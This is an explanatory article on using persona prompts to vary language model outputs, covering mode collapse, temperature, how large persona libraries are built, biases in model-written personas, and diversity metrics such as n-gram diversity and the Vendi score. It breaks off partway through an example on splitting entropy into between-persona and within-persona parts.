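# Persona prompting as a way to vary language model outputs, and what alignment tuning does to that variety

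## What is a persona prompt, and why is it used to vary outputs?

A persona prompt is a passage in a language model's input that describes a person whose viewpoint the model should take, or for whom it should write. People often use persona prompts to vary a model's outputs, because language models tend to repeat themselves and changing the person described is an easy way to get different responses.

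Without a persona, an assistant asked to "Write a metaphor about time" will very likely write that time is a river, carrying us forward whether or not we swim (the answers here are invented for illustration). If the same model gets the same request with the sentence "You are a night nurse on a cardiac ward" in front of it, it might write that time is a drip that nobody looks at until it stops. With the persona of a twelve-year-old who plays in chess tournaments, it might write that time is a second opponent, sitting beside the first.

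The description can take many forms. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) created 150 simulated subjects for an experiment on the colours people associate with words by filling a one-sentence template with a random race, gender, home town, state, age and occupation. Other prompts give a talent but no biography. For example, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) told models to be a poet known for startling imagery. Getting many different answers usually requires a set of personas, and libraries such as Persona Hub store descriptions by the billion.

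### Sampling, temperature and tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same request can yield different answers. If x is the request and y is a complete answer, the model is drawing y from a probability distribution, p(y | x).

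Temperature controls how even the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three words could follow "Time is a", and at temperature T = 1 "river" had a probability of 0.80, "thief" 0.15 and "weaver" 0.05. At T = 0.5, the probability of "river" rises to about 0.96. At T = 2, it falls to about 0.59, while "thief" rises to 0.26 and "weaver" to 0.15. As T approaches 0, the probability of "river" approaches 1.

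Raising the temperature to reduce repetition does not change the ranking of possible next tokens, so "river" stays more likely than "thief" at every setting. Most of the many thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary are wrong at any given point, and a high temperature makes these more likely too, along with the good alternatives. Murthy and colleagues cite earlier work in which temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4, where text stays coherent, added too little variation to undo models' flattened portraits of demographic groups. Many commercial services also ignore the setting. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models, and 47 returned answers as varied as before.

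The distribution comes from training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow "Write a metaphor about time" with a second homework question. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and lay out a reply. Preference tuning then moves it toward answers that people or AI judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict those preferences and supplies a reward, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on ranked answers without the separate model. Instruction tuning and preference tuning together make up alignment tuning. Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier,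 Chen and West, 2026) found that answers were already strikingly alike after instruction tuning alone, and found signs that base models favour the same answers, so preference tuning does not explain all the sameness.

### How much models repeat themselves

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give the same few answers to a question that has many good ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration, and it won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS 2025 conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

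To collect questions that people really ask chatbots, Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept 37,426 English, non-toxic messages of moderate length. They then used GPT-4o to select those with many valid answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended queries, including requests for brainstorming and creative writing. To check the selection, 86 people judged a sample of 100 queries, with three people rating each one. A majority of raters judged the query open-ended in 89% of cases, and in about 35% of individual ratings, the rater estimated that the query had more than twenty reasonable answers.

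For the main experiment, the team sampled 50 answers to each of 100 queries from every model. They set the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.9, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They ran more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, and the similarity score for two answers was the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with a maximum of 1.

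Answers from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The team also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each query and selected the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if each model had a distinct style. The team described two clusters among the answers to a request for a metaphor about time, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

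Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the original baseline for these scores was too easy to beat. It compared answers to the same query with answers to unrelated queries, which score about 0.11, and any two sensible replies to one question will score higher than that. As a stricter test, they took pairs of answers that respond to the same query with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

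The basic repetition is not in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on 15 mostly newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 metaphors for time and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside a long tail of rarer images, so "two clusters" was a poor description. Neither team has a set of human answers to the same queries. People have been calling time a river since Heraclitus, and they might do it nearly as often as the models.

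Parikh avoids both difficulties by asking for single words instead of using embeddings. The prompts cover 96 categories and have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only". Each of the 105 models answered most of them eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word", where any English word was allowed. In 20 categories that overlap with published norms for people, the top answer accounts for 69% of model answers on average and 36% of human first responses. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Still, a broader human sample would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

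It is less clear whether the problem is growing, but newer models can't be counted on to fix the repetition by themselves. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that answers from different providers were becoming more similar. On the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat queries it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Parikh finds no trend across the field after separating small models from flagships. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conformist, while several of the newer Claude models became less so.

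### What a persona changes

Persona prompting assumes that a model can write as many different people, even if its usual answer shows only one of them. Training text comes from a great many people, and a model that continues text well must be able to continue all sorts of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who has never settled on an object. Each reply rules out some objects but leaves many possible, just as a conversation narrows the set of roles the model could be playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar account, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

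A little notation makes the guess easier to examine. Let v stand for a viewpoint the model can write from. The default distribution is then a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σᵥ p(v | x) · p(y | x, v)

If one viewpoint has nearly all the weight p(v | x), the others contribute next to nothing, and fifty more samples will mostly repeat "river". Adding a description of a person to the prompt makes the model sample from p(y | x, persona) instead, which shifts weight to viewpoints that fit the description. This can make "drip" more likely than "river", which changing the temperature cannot do. The mixture is only a way of thinking about the model's behaviour, and nothing inside the network has to correspond to a separate v.

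Given a set of personas, the experimenter keeps x fixed, draws answers under each persona and pools them. The pool varies for two reasons. Repeated answers under one persona differ (within-persona variety), and changing the persona shifts the distribution of answers (between-persona variety). Personas are useful because of the between-persona variety. If the nurse and the chess player both write about rivers, the persona descriptions have added no more variety than plain resampling would have.

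Personas do make a model's answers less alike. When Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, gave a Gemma model personas picked at random from a pool, the average similarity of its answers to Infinity-Chat queries fell from 0.946 to 0.864. (They used a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues, so the drop is informative but the similarity levels can't be compared between the two studies.) Less similar answers don't necessarily contain more new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues' startling poet persona spread the embeddings of metaphors considerably, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that chance could easily produce.

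A new description can also lead models to repeat a new set of answers. Parikh compared a request for a fruit with a request for an unusual fruit on 44 models. The plain request produced 4 distinct fruits and the unusual one 12, but 44% of the unusual answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The word "unusual" is not a persona, but a single persona, such as an eccentric poet, would probably also produce a few answers repeatedly, which is a good argument for using many different personas.

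### Three aims

People who use personas to get "more variety" may want different things. A novelist short of ideas wants a wider range of outputs, whether or not a real person would have come up with them. Someone testing a health chatbot wants every kind of answer real users give, including rare ones, to appear at least once. A pollster needs answers in the same proportions as people give them.

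Suppose that, of 1,000 adults given an unexpected day off, 600 would rest at home, 300 would go out, 90 would catch up on work and 10 would volunteer. Four personas, one for each answer, would cover every option but make a very inaccurate poll, because they would put volunteers at 25% when the true figure is 1%. Ten personas in census proportions might split six, three, one and zero across the four answers, which is close to the real shares but leaves out volunteering. Personas such as a pirate, a medieval abbot and a ship's computer would give the most varied answers, but we would learn almost nothing from them about the 1,000 adults.

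Anyone who knows the true shares can correct the poll by reweighting the four personas, but no weighting can recover an answer that never appeared. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to put coverage ahead of matching proportions, and adds that rare, extreme users often cause the failures in a stress test. In its results, populations built for coverage also came closer to the real distribution of human traits than baselines designed to mirror human statistics. This is evidence against copying the census into the persona set and trusting that the answers will follow.

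A model's answers can be too varied to match people's. In the word-listing norms that Parikh used, 66% of the American participants named the United States when asked to name a country. The models gave that answer twice in 820 tries and otherwise named Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

Moon and colleagues measured a related conflict between representing a population and getting the widest range of ideas. From one pool of written descriptions, they selected some persona sets to represent the pool and others whose personas were as far apart as possible. By their measure, the representative selection covered 90.1% of the pool and the far-apart selection covered 0.5%. This is coverage of persona descriptions, which may differ from coverage of human answers. The far-apart sets produced more varied answers in all twelve matched comparisons on the Alternate Uses Task and Infinity-Chat.

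## How are large persona libraries built?

A patient researcher can write fifty persona descriptions by hand, and a template with random ages and occupations can produce any number, but these will all lack detail. The large libraries released since 2024 mostly use language models to write the descriptions. They differ mainly in the source material the model is given, which may be a web page, a census table, a list of attributes or one person's social media posts.

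Developers often train one model on text written by another, and Persona Hub, the library that popularised the approach, was built to make that text more varied. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, argue that because models repeat themselves, generating a billion different maths problems takes a very large number of different prompts. Some earlier methods built each prompt around an example from a seed collection, and the results stayed close to the examples. Others used a list of topics, which someone had to compile for each subject. A persona can be added to almost any request, and the web has a practically endless supply of text to infer personas from.

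### Persona Hub, step by step

The first step infers a persona from a text. Ge and colleagues showed a model a piece of web text and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. From a clinical guideline on injections for children, the model inferred a paediatric nurse who gives the injections and looks after the children's safety and comfort. The team asked for descriptions as specific as possible, and detailed texts helped the model produce them. From a passage about LK-99, a material that its discoverers believed was a room-temperature superconductor, the model inferred a physicist who specialises in superconductivity and would want to follow news about LK-99. The team ran this step over RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text.

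Some people, such as the children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew that Ge and colleagues mention, rarely show up as the likely reader or writer of a web page. To reach them, the second step asks the model who has a close relationship with the persona it has just described. The nurse persona led to a chronically ill child who relies on her during injections, a colleague who supports young patients through medical procedures, and a representative of the company that supplies the clinic. The team repeated this step for six rounds, based on the idea that six acquaintances link any two people.

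If every persona led to three others, as the nurse does in the published illustration, six rounds would add 1,092 personas to the one drawn from a web page. The model would generate all of these additional personas by predicting who is likely to know whom, so only the nurse would be based directly on text from the web.

Billions of descriptions made in this way contain many near-copies, which the team removed in two passes. The first pass compares words. If A and B are the sets of words in two descriptions, their Jaccard similarity is

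J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing every pair among billions would take far too long, so the team used a standard shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns a number to each word, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number in each description. Two descriptions have the same smallest number with a probability equal to J. With 128 hash functions, each description shrinks to 128 numbers, and the share of positions at which two descriptions agree is an estimate of J. The team set the threshold for removal at 0.9.

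At that level the first pass removes little more than copies. "A paediatric nurse who gives injections to children" has eight different words. If "children" is changed to "toddlers", the two descriptions share seven of nine words, a similarity of 0.78, so the first pass keeps both. In a description with twenty different words, changing one word gives a similarity of 19/21, or about 0.905, and the first pass removes one of the two descriptions. Changing two words gives 18/22, or about 0.82, and it keeps both.

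The second pass targets reworded duplicates. The team compared personas using an OpenAI embedding model and dropped those whose cosine similarity to another exceeded 0.9. They note that someone who needs only a million personas could apply a stricter limit, such as 0.5. After they removed low-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

Ge and colleagues compare this total to 13% of the world's population, but the descriptions aren't tied to particular people, and the same sort of nurse can appear under many wordings. Outsiders can't inspect the whole library. The team first released 200,000 personas, along with samples a model had made from them: 50,000 maths problems, 50,000 logic problems, 50,000 user requests and smaller numbers of articles, game characters and software tools. In February 2025 it added 370 million "expert" personas with unusual skills.

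### From a persona to training data

Ge and colleagues describe three ways to turn a persona into a piece of data:

- **Zero-shot.** The prompt contains only the request and the persona, as in "Create a challenging math problem with the following persona: a chemical kinetics researcher". The model has the most freedom here.
- **Few-shot.** The same request follows several example problems, which makes the result more likely to have the right form and difficulty.
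- **Persona-enhanced few-shot.** Each example also comes with a persona who fits it. A problem about the vector spaces of volleyball and soccer strategies, for instance, sits beside a volleyball player who thinks that soccer takes less skill. This makes the link between person and problem plainer to the model, but someone has to infer a persona for every example first.

To simulate user requests, the team took its examples from real chatbot conversations in WildChat and inferred a persona for each. It found that the simulated requests resembled real ones more closely than zero-shot requests did.

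A persona can change a math problem's story or the mathematics needed to solve it. When the persona was a linguist, the model wrote a problem about 100 conversations, of which 60 contain "How are you?", 45 contain "Thank you" and 20 contain both. The task is to find how many contain at least one of the phrases. This is an ordinary exercise on overlapping sets (the answer is 85), and only its story involves linguistics. When the persona was a professor of group theory, the model wrote a question about subgroups and automorphisms, which requires different mathematics. The variety a library adds therefore depends on how many of its personas have knowledge relevant to the task.

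The main test of the method was a training run. The team picked 1.09 million personas, had GPT-4 write one maths problem for each with the zero-shot form, and had GPT-4o solve them. It held back 20,000 problems and trained Qwen2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the remaining 1.07 million. The trained model solved 64.9% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. This was a high score for such a small model in 2024, when Qwen's own assistant of the same size scored 49.6% and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.5%. Two mathematicians also checked 200 of the harder synthetic problems and found seven invalid.

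The result is now dated, and it never showed how much the personas contributed, because the reported evaluation has no equally large dataset made without them. A fair control would keep GPT-4, GPT-4o, Qwen2-7B and the number of problems the same, but remove the persona from the prompt or replace it with a random mathematical topic. Qwen's assistant can't serve as that control, because its developers trained it on different data. Ge and colleagues did find that less similar personas tend to produce less similar problems, so repeating the prompt a million times without personas would probably have done worse, though a good list of topics might have done just as well.

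*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, comes a little closer to a controlled test. Its developers used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to make 284,919 examples, 30% of their instruction-tuning data. These included about 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 Python exercises and 30,000 requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as an answer of exactly three paragraphs. The developers then retrained their eight-billion-parameter model without the persona data.

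The score on IFEval, a benchmark of such checkable constraints, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The other changes were small. MATH fell from 31.5 to 30.1, and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, fell from 86.2 to 84.5. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 76.2 to 76.8, although the accompanying text lists it among the scores that dropped.

The fall on IFEval can be explained without personas. The 30,000 requests covered 25 types of constraint from IFEval itself and were the only dataset in the instruction-tuning mix devoted to precise constraints, so removing them took away the model's practice for the test. The persona maths problems made up about two thirds of all the maths examples, but removing them lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points, compared with 8 points when all the maths data was removed. Other maths data evidently made up for most of the loss.

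Persona data did no better at the next stage, preference tuning. The maths and coding versions did not improve the scores they were meant to raise and slightly lowered the average, so the developers kept only the version with checkable constraints. All these comparisons remove the persona-based examples entirely, so they show the effect of the extra data but very little about how similar data without personas would have performed.

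### Census data, and what a model adds to it

Persona Hub infers its personas from web texts, so the number of nurses, gamers or physicists depends on those texts. That may be fine for maths problems, but simulating a country requires groups such as pensioners in the right proportions. Nemotron-Personas, a family of datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts from population statistics instead.

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how to build personas in four stages. A program first draws a score for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a bell curve, then replaces the scores with short verbal descriptions. It then draws characteristics such as age, education, occupation, marital status and location from a statistical model of census and similar data. This model preserves the links between characteristics,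 since drawing each one independently would eventually produce impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon. Next, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Finally, a language model condenses everything into several short descriptions, each on one topic, such as work, sport, art, travel or food. NVIDIA uses the results to train its own models, for example by giving simulated users a character or by varying the stories in logic puzzles.

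NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) discloses that its statistical model for the American data assumes that occupation does not depend on where people live, among people of the same age, sex and education. A man of a given age and education is then as likely to be a fisherman in Kansas as on the coast of Maine.

NVIDIA counts each description in a record as a separate persona, and its published sizes for the American dataset range from 600,000 to 9 million personas. The first release, in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), had 100,000 records with six descriptions each, or 600,000 personas. By October 2025, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) gave the figure as 6 million. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* shows how such totals are calculated, multiplying one million records by six personas each. An extended American version has nine descriptions for each of its one million records,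 which makes 9 million personas.

Across the whole family, NVIDIA counts 53 million personas for seven countries, but these come from about 8 million records, according to the row counts on its *Nemotron-Personas* collection page. The later Belgian dataset is an exception, with 1.2 million rows and 300,000 personas. Records are the better unit for judging variety, since each one contains several descriptions of the same person, with the same age and town.

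Census data supply only the demographic part of each record. A model writes the rest, which can badly distort a simulated population. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* by comparing four kinds of persona that differed in how much a model had written. The simplest kind held only facts such as age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data on how these occur together. In the second kind, a model also chose income, education, occupation and similar details from fixed categories. In the third, it added answers to open questions such as political affiliation and favourite leisure activities. For the fourth, it wrote a free-form description around the census facts.

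The team sampled 1,000 people per state and had six open, assistant-tuned models write the three richer kinds of persona, about a million in total. Models then answered multiple-choice questions as these people, including how they would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Each simulation's score was 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real results. For a two-way vote, this distance is the gap between the simulated and real shares, so a simulated 70% against a real 48% would score 0.78.

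The plainest personas came closest to the real election results. As models wrote more of each persona, the simulated voters moved to the left. With free descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70B, every simulated state voted Democratic in 2024, whereas the Republican candidate actually carried 31 states. The shift was similar for 2016 and 2020, whose results were probably in the models' training data. It also persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. Changing the prompt to encourage neutrality made no substantial difference.

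The pattern also appeared outside elections. On 20 questions about other subjects, personas with more model-written detail more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These questions had no human answers for comparison, so the team also used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys. Agreement with real answers again varied with the kind of persona.

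An automatic sentiment measure rated the persona descriptions as more positive and more subjective the more of their content a model had written. The free-form descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. The personas answer surveys differently from Americans partly because nearly all of them are described as proud of their heritage and active in their community.

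The added detail may itself be a second cause. The plain personas consist of little more than demographics and a state, so a model can fall back on what it knows about how that state votes. A long description of somebody's hobbies could obscure this clue, even if the description were fair. This would explain some of the loss of accuracy, but not why the errors lean the same way so consistently.

It is also unclear from the study how much alignment tuning contributes to the lean, because no base model was used to write personas for comparison. The chat version of another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election, so the lean is not always to the left.

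Li, Chen and colleagues did not test Nemotron-Personas, which also takes demographics from census data and has a model write the descriptions. NVIDIA's personality scores may offer some protection against overly cheerful personas, since about three in ten personas are assigned a high or very high score for neuroticism, which the model has to work into their story. The quality checks NVIDIA presents for the American data mostly cover demographics, such as marital status by age or the share of graduates in each state, and these could all be right even if the hobbies and ambitions were too cheerful.

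Researchers often use personas without addressing whom they represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI venues. Of these, 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

### Giving the model less to invent

Several newer designs are meant to keep the detail while leaving fewer choices to the model. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first built a large catalogue of personal attributes. They had GPT-4.1-mini search chatbot conversations for questions whose best answer depends on who is asking, which yielded 62,224 question-and-answer pairs. The model then extracted attributes from these pairs and arranged them in a tree under twelve broad headings. One branch, for example, runs from lifestyle to food preference to vegan. The tree has 8,496 nodes.

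To create a person, the program takes attributes such as age, gender, occupation and location from fixed tables. The model infers values and an outlook from them, writes up to three episodes from the person's life, and derives hobbies from the episodes. The program then picks further attributes from the tree. Half are close in meaning to the existing profile, 30% are at a middle distance and 20% are far away, so that the profile includes some surprises. The model fills these in one by one, given the profile so far.

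Each profile has around 200 attributes, though GPT-4o found only about 51 in the finished text. By the same count, Persona Hub's descriptions have 4. When the team varied the number of attributes, the quality of personalised advice peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and was lower at 300.

Wang and colleagues also compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, using six questions and 100 simulated people in each of six countries. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. Averaged over the countries, it was 0.57 for a simple prompt that relied on the respondent's nationality, 0.37 for OpenCharacter, an earlier set of less detailed synthetic personas, and 0.32 for DeepPersona. Most of the improvement came from using individual personas, and a smaller part from the extra detail.

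The largest library by number of records hardly needs a model to invent its synthetic people. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe each person by 1,290 characteristics with a fixed list of values for each, and sample them in an order that respects their dependencies. Education depends on age, for instance, and skill in English depends on first language and region. If xᵢ is the value of characteristic i, the probability of a whole person x is

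p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | the characteristics that i depends on)

Each factor is proportional to the product of three numbers. The first is the share of the whole population with a given value of a characteristic. The second adjusts this share for the person's other characteristics. The third is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of the population speak English natively, 10% fluently, 15% moderately and 20% at a basic level, while 50% speak none. For a North American whose first language is English, these shares might be multiplied by adjustments of 100, 5, 1 and 0.5, with 0 for speaking no English, which is impossible. The products are 5, 0.5, 0.15, 0.1 and 0. Dividing each by their sum gives an 87% chance of native English, 9% of fluent, 3% of moderate and 2% of basic. This method keeps unlikely cases that a model might leave out if it relied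 on its own sense of what is typical.

This procedure can generate any number of records, so the total of 8.3 billion is mostly a matter of choice. The public release has 999,847 records, of which 400,000 are synthetic and 599,847 come from data about real people, without names or contact details. Most of the records based on real people come from two sources. Wikipedia biographies make up nearly a third of the whole release, and a survey of software developers makes up another 11%. Li, Hao and colleagues chose the synthetic records to bring the release closer to world statistics on age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, considering each separately. The release could therefore have the right shares of women and of people over 65 but still have too few older women.

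It is also unclear how many of the 1,290 characteristics affect what a model does. In 400 trials with ten behavioural traits, models showed the assigned trait, or correctly held it back, 91.5% of the time, but the researchers had chosen those traits to test directly. In another study, simulated users asked a chatbot for a meal plan and stated how likely they were to follow it. None of 82 characteristics had a statistically reliable association with that stated likelihood. This suggests that two records can differ in many characteristics and still lead to the same output.

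Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) built the personas in *SYNTHIA* from public posts on the social network Bluesky. They kept English-language users with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years, which left about 170 million posts from 650,000 users. After removing names and other identifying details, they had a small open model write a first-person life story for each of about 3,000 users. The dataset also records which of these users follow each other.

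Stories based on a real person's posts contradicted themselves less often. A judge model found contradictions in 18% of Synthia's stories, compared with 63% of stories from Anthology, a method in which the model makes up the whole life, and 4% of descriptions by human authors. The judge agreed with human annotators 69% of the time, so these percentages are rough. Synthia's stories still contained many made-up details. In a check of 250 stories, the posts supported 58% of the claims when the model was given fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it was given more than 200.

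Synthia did only modestly better than Anthology on opinion surveys. Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real answers in two rounds of an American survey panel. The two tied at 0.35 in one round, and Synthia was closer in the other, at 0.38 against Anthology's 0.43. The corresponding distances among real respondents were 0.06 and 0.08. Bluesky's users are also not a cross-section of the public, and personas built from real posts leave out people who don't post.

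| Library | Size | Starting material | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Hub | 1,015,863,523 descriptions | Web text, then relationships suggested by a model | 200,000 personas, then 370 million expert personas |
| Nemotron-Personas-USA | 1 million records, 6 million descriptions | Census statistics and personality scores | Full dataset, open licence |
| DeepPersona | A generator, about 200 attributes per person | Attribute tree from chatbot conversations | Code, tree and profiles promised |
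| Synthia | About 3,000 life stories | Bluesky posts | Stories and follower network, for research |
| MatrAIx | 8.3 billion records | Population statistics, biographies, reviews and surveys | 999,847 records |

Filtering out similar descriptions can greatly shrink a persona library. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk, 2026) pooled about 40 million descriptions from four public collections, including Persona Hub and the American Nemotron data, to build a library of simulated buyers. MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 cut the pool to 4.2 million, and an embedding filter, also at 0.9, cut it to about one million.

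Persona Hub's makers had used the same two thresholds but a different embedding model. Merging collections can also create duplicates that none had alone, so Persona Hub's share of near-duplicates may be much lower. When a model sorted the remaining million personas by industry, 60% still fell under three of the 511 labels ("general", education technology and consulting). Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk attribute this to the original collections' emphasis on education and careers.

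## How is variety in outputs measured?

Researchers measure the variety of outputs directly, because a varied persona library doesn't guarantee varied outputs. Some measures compare wording and others compare meaning, so two answers can count as similar on one measure and different on another.

### Wording

Measures of variety in wording detect repeated words and phrases. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) compared the common ones on news summaries written by people and by six language models.

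The compression ratio measures repetition using file compression, which stores repeated passages in a shortened form. The researcher joins all the outputs into one file, compresses it with the program gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. A higher ratio means more repetition. Some papers invert the fraction, including *SPA* (2026), which is about teaching models new facts from rewritten articles. In those papers, a higher ratio means more variety.

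N-gram diversity counts runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams. The researcher joins the outputs together and adds up four fractions:

NGD = Σₙ (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

The n-gram diversity score adds up the share of distinct word sequences at each length from one to four words, so its maximum is 4, when nothing repeats. Self-repetition measures the reuse of longer phrases across outputs. For each four-word sequence in an output, the researcher counts how many other outputs contain it. The output's score is the logarithm of the sum of these counts plus 1. The self-repetition score is the average over all outputs, and it is 0 if no two outputs share a four-word sequence.

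None of these measures can detect when two differently worded answers share an idea. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" have an n-gram diversity of 3.17 because three of their words repeat. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" share no words, so they score the maximum of 4, although both compare time to moving water. A persona that only changes the model's vocabulary can therefore raise the score without adding an idea.

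Shaib and colleagues also compressed sequences of grammatical tags, such as noun and verb, instead of the words. This detects sentence patterns that recur with different words, and it showed more differences between human and model summaries than any other measure they tried.

Length distorts many of these scores, because longer texts have more room for repetition. In one of the news collections, full articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while human summaries averaging 52 words had 2.28. Cutting the texts to equal length brought the ratios to 2.27 and 2.19. The most repetitive model also changed, from StableLM to Llama 2.

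The same problem affects persona experiments. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer 100 creative-writing requests. Adding detailed personas lowered the compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.71. Asking for answers about as long as human-written ones, without personas, lowered it to 2.57, a change about three times as large. But length doesn't always explain the result. In the metaphor experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, the startling poet persona spread the embeddings the most even though its answers were about 26% shorter than the plain ones.

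### Meaning

To compare meaning, researchers usually average the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers, as Jiang and colleagues did. This average becomes less informative as the number of ideas grows. Suppose a large sample contains m equally common ideas, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share an idea and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 1/m. Going from one idea to two lowers it from 1 to 0.5, but going from ten to twenty lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.05.

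Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would double in both cases. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number if a few species dominate. The Vendi score is an effective number of different answers. For n answers, let K be the n × n matrix that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

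Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of species shares in the formula. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, both are 0.5, and the score is exp(ln 2) = 2, or two effective answers. If s = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is exp(0.199), or about 1.22. If the two answers are identical, s = 1 and the score is 1.

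The Vendi score depends heavily on how the researcher measures similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between metaphors with different ideas. At that similarity, two metaphors count as 1.53 effective answers, and fifty would count as only 5.8. The score is therefore useful for comparing sets of answers under the same embedding model, but it isn't a literal count of ideas.

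Variants of the Vendi Score give rare answers more or less weight. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends a variant sensitive to rare items for measuring diversity, and one sensitive to duplicates for detecting memorised material. Someone looking for unusual opinions would want the first, since the ordinary score changes little when one odd answer is added to hundreds of common ones.

Another approach is to group answers that mean the same thing and measure how evenly they are spread over the groups. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) does this with a measure called relaxed semantic entropy, which needs no embeddings. This approach comes closer to counting ideas, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same idea, such as whether a river and an ocean are one metaphor or two.

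### How much of the variety comes from the persona

All the measures so far describe a pool of answers without showing where its variety came from. Entropy makes it possible to separate the sources. Let x be the request, P a persona drawn at random from the persona set, and Y the answer, sorted by idea. The entropy of the pooled answers is

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

It is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it gives two answers equally often. It splits exactly into two parts:

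H(Y | x) = I(Y; P | x) + H(Y | x, P)

Between-persona variety is the mutual information I(Y; P | x), or how much knowing the persona helps predict the answer. Within-persona variety is H(Y | x, P), the average entropy of repeated answers under one persona.

Suppose there are two personas, a nurse and a chess player, and two possible metaphors, a river and a thief:

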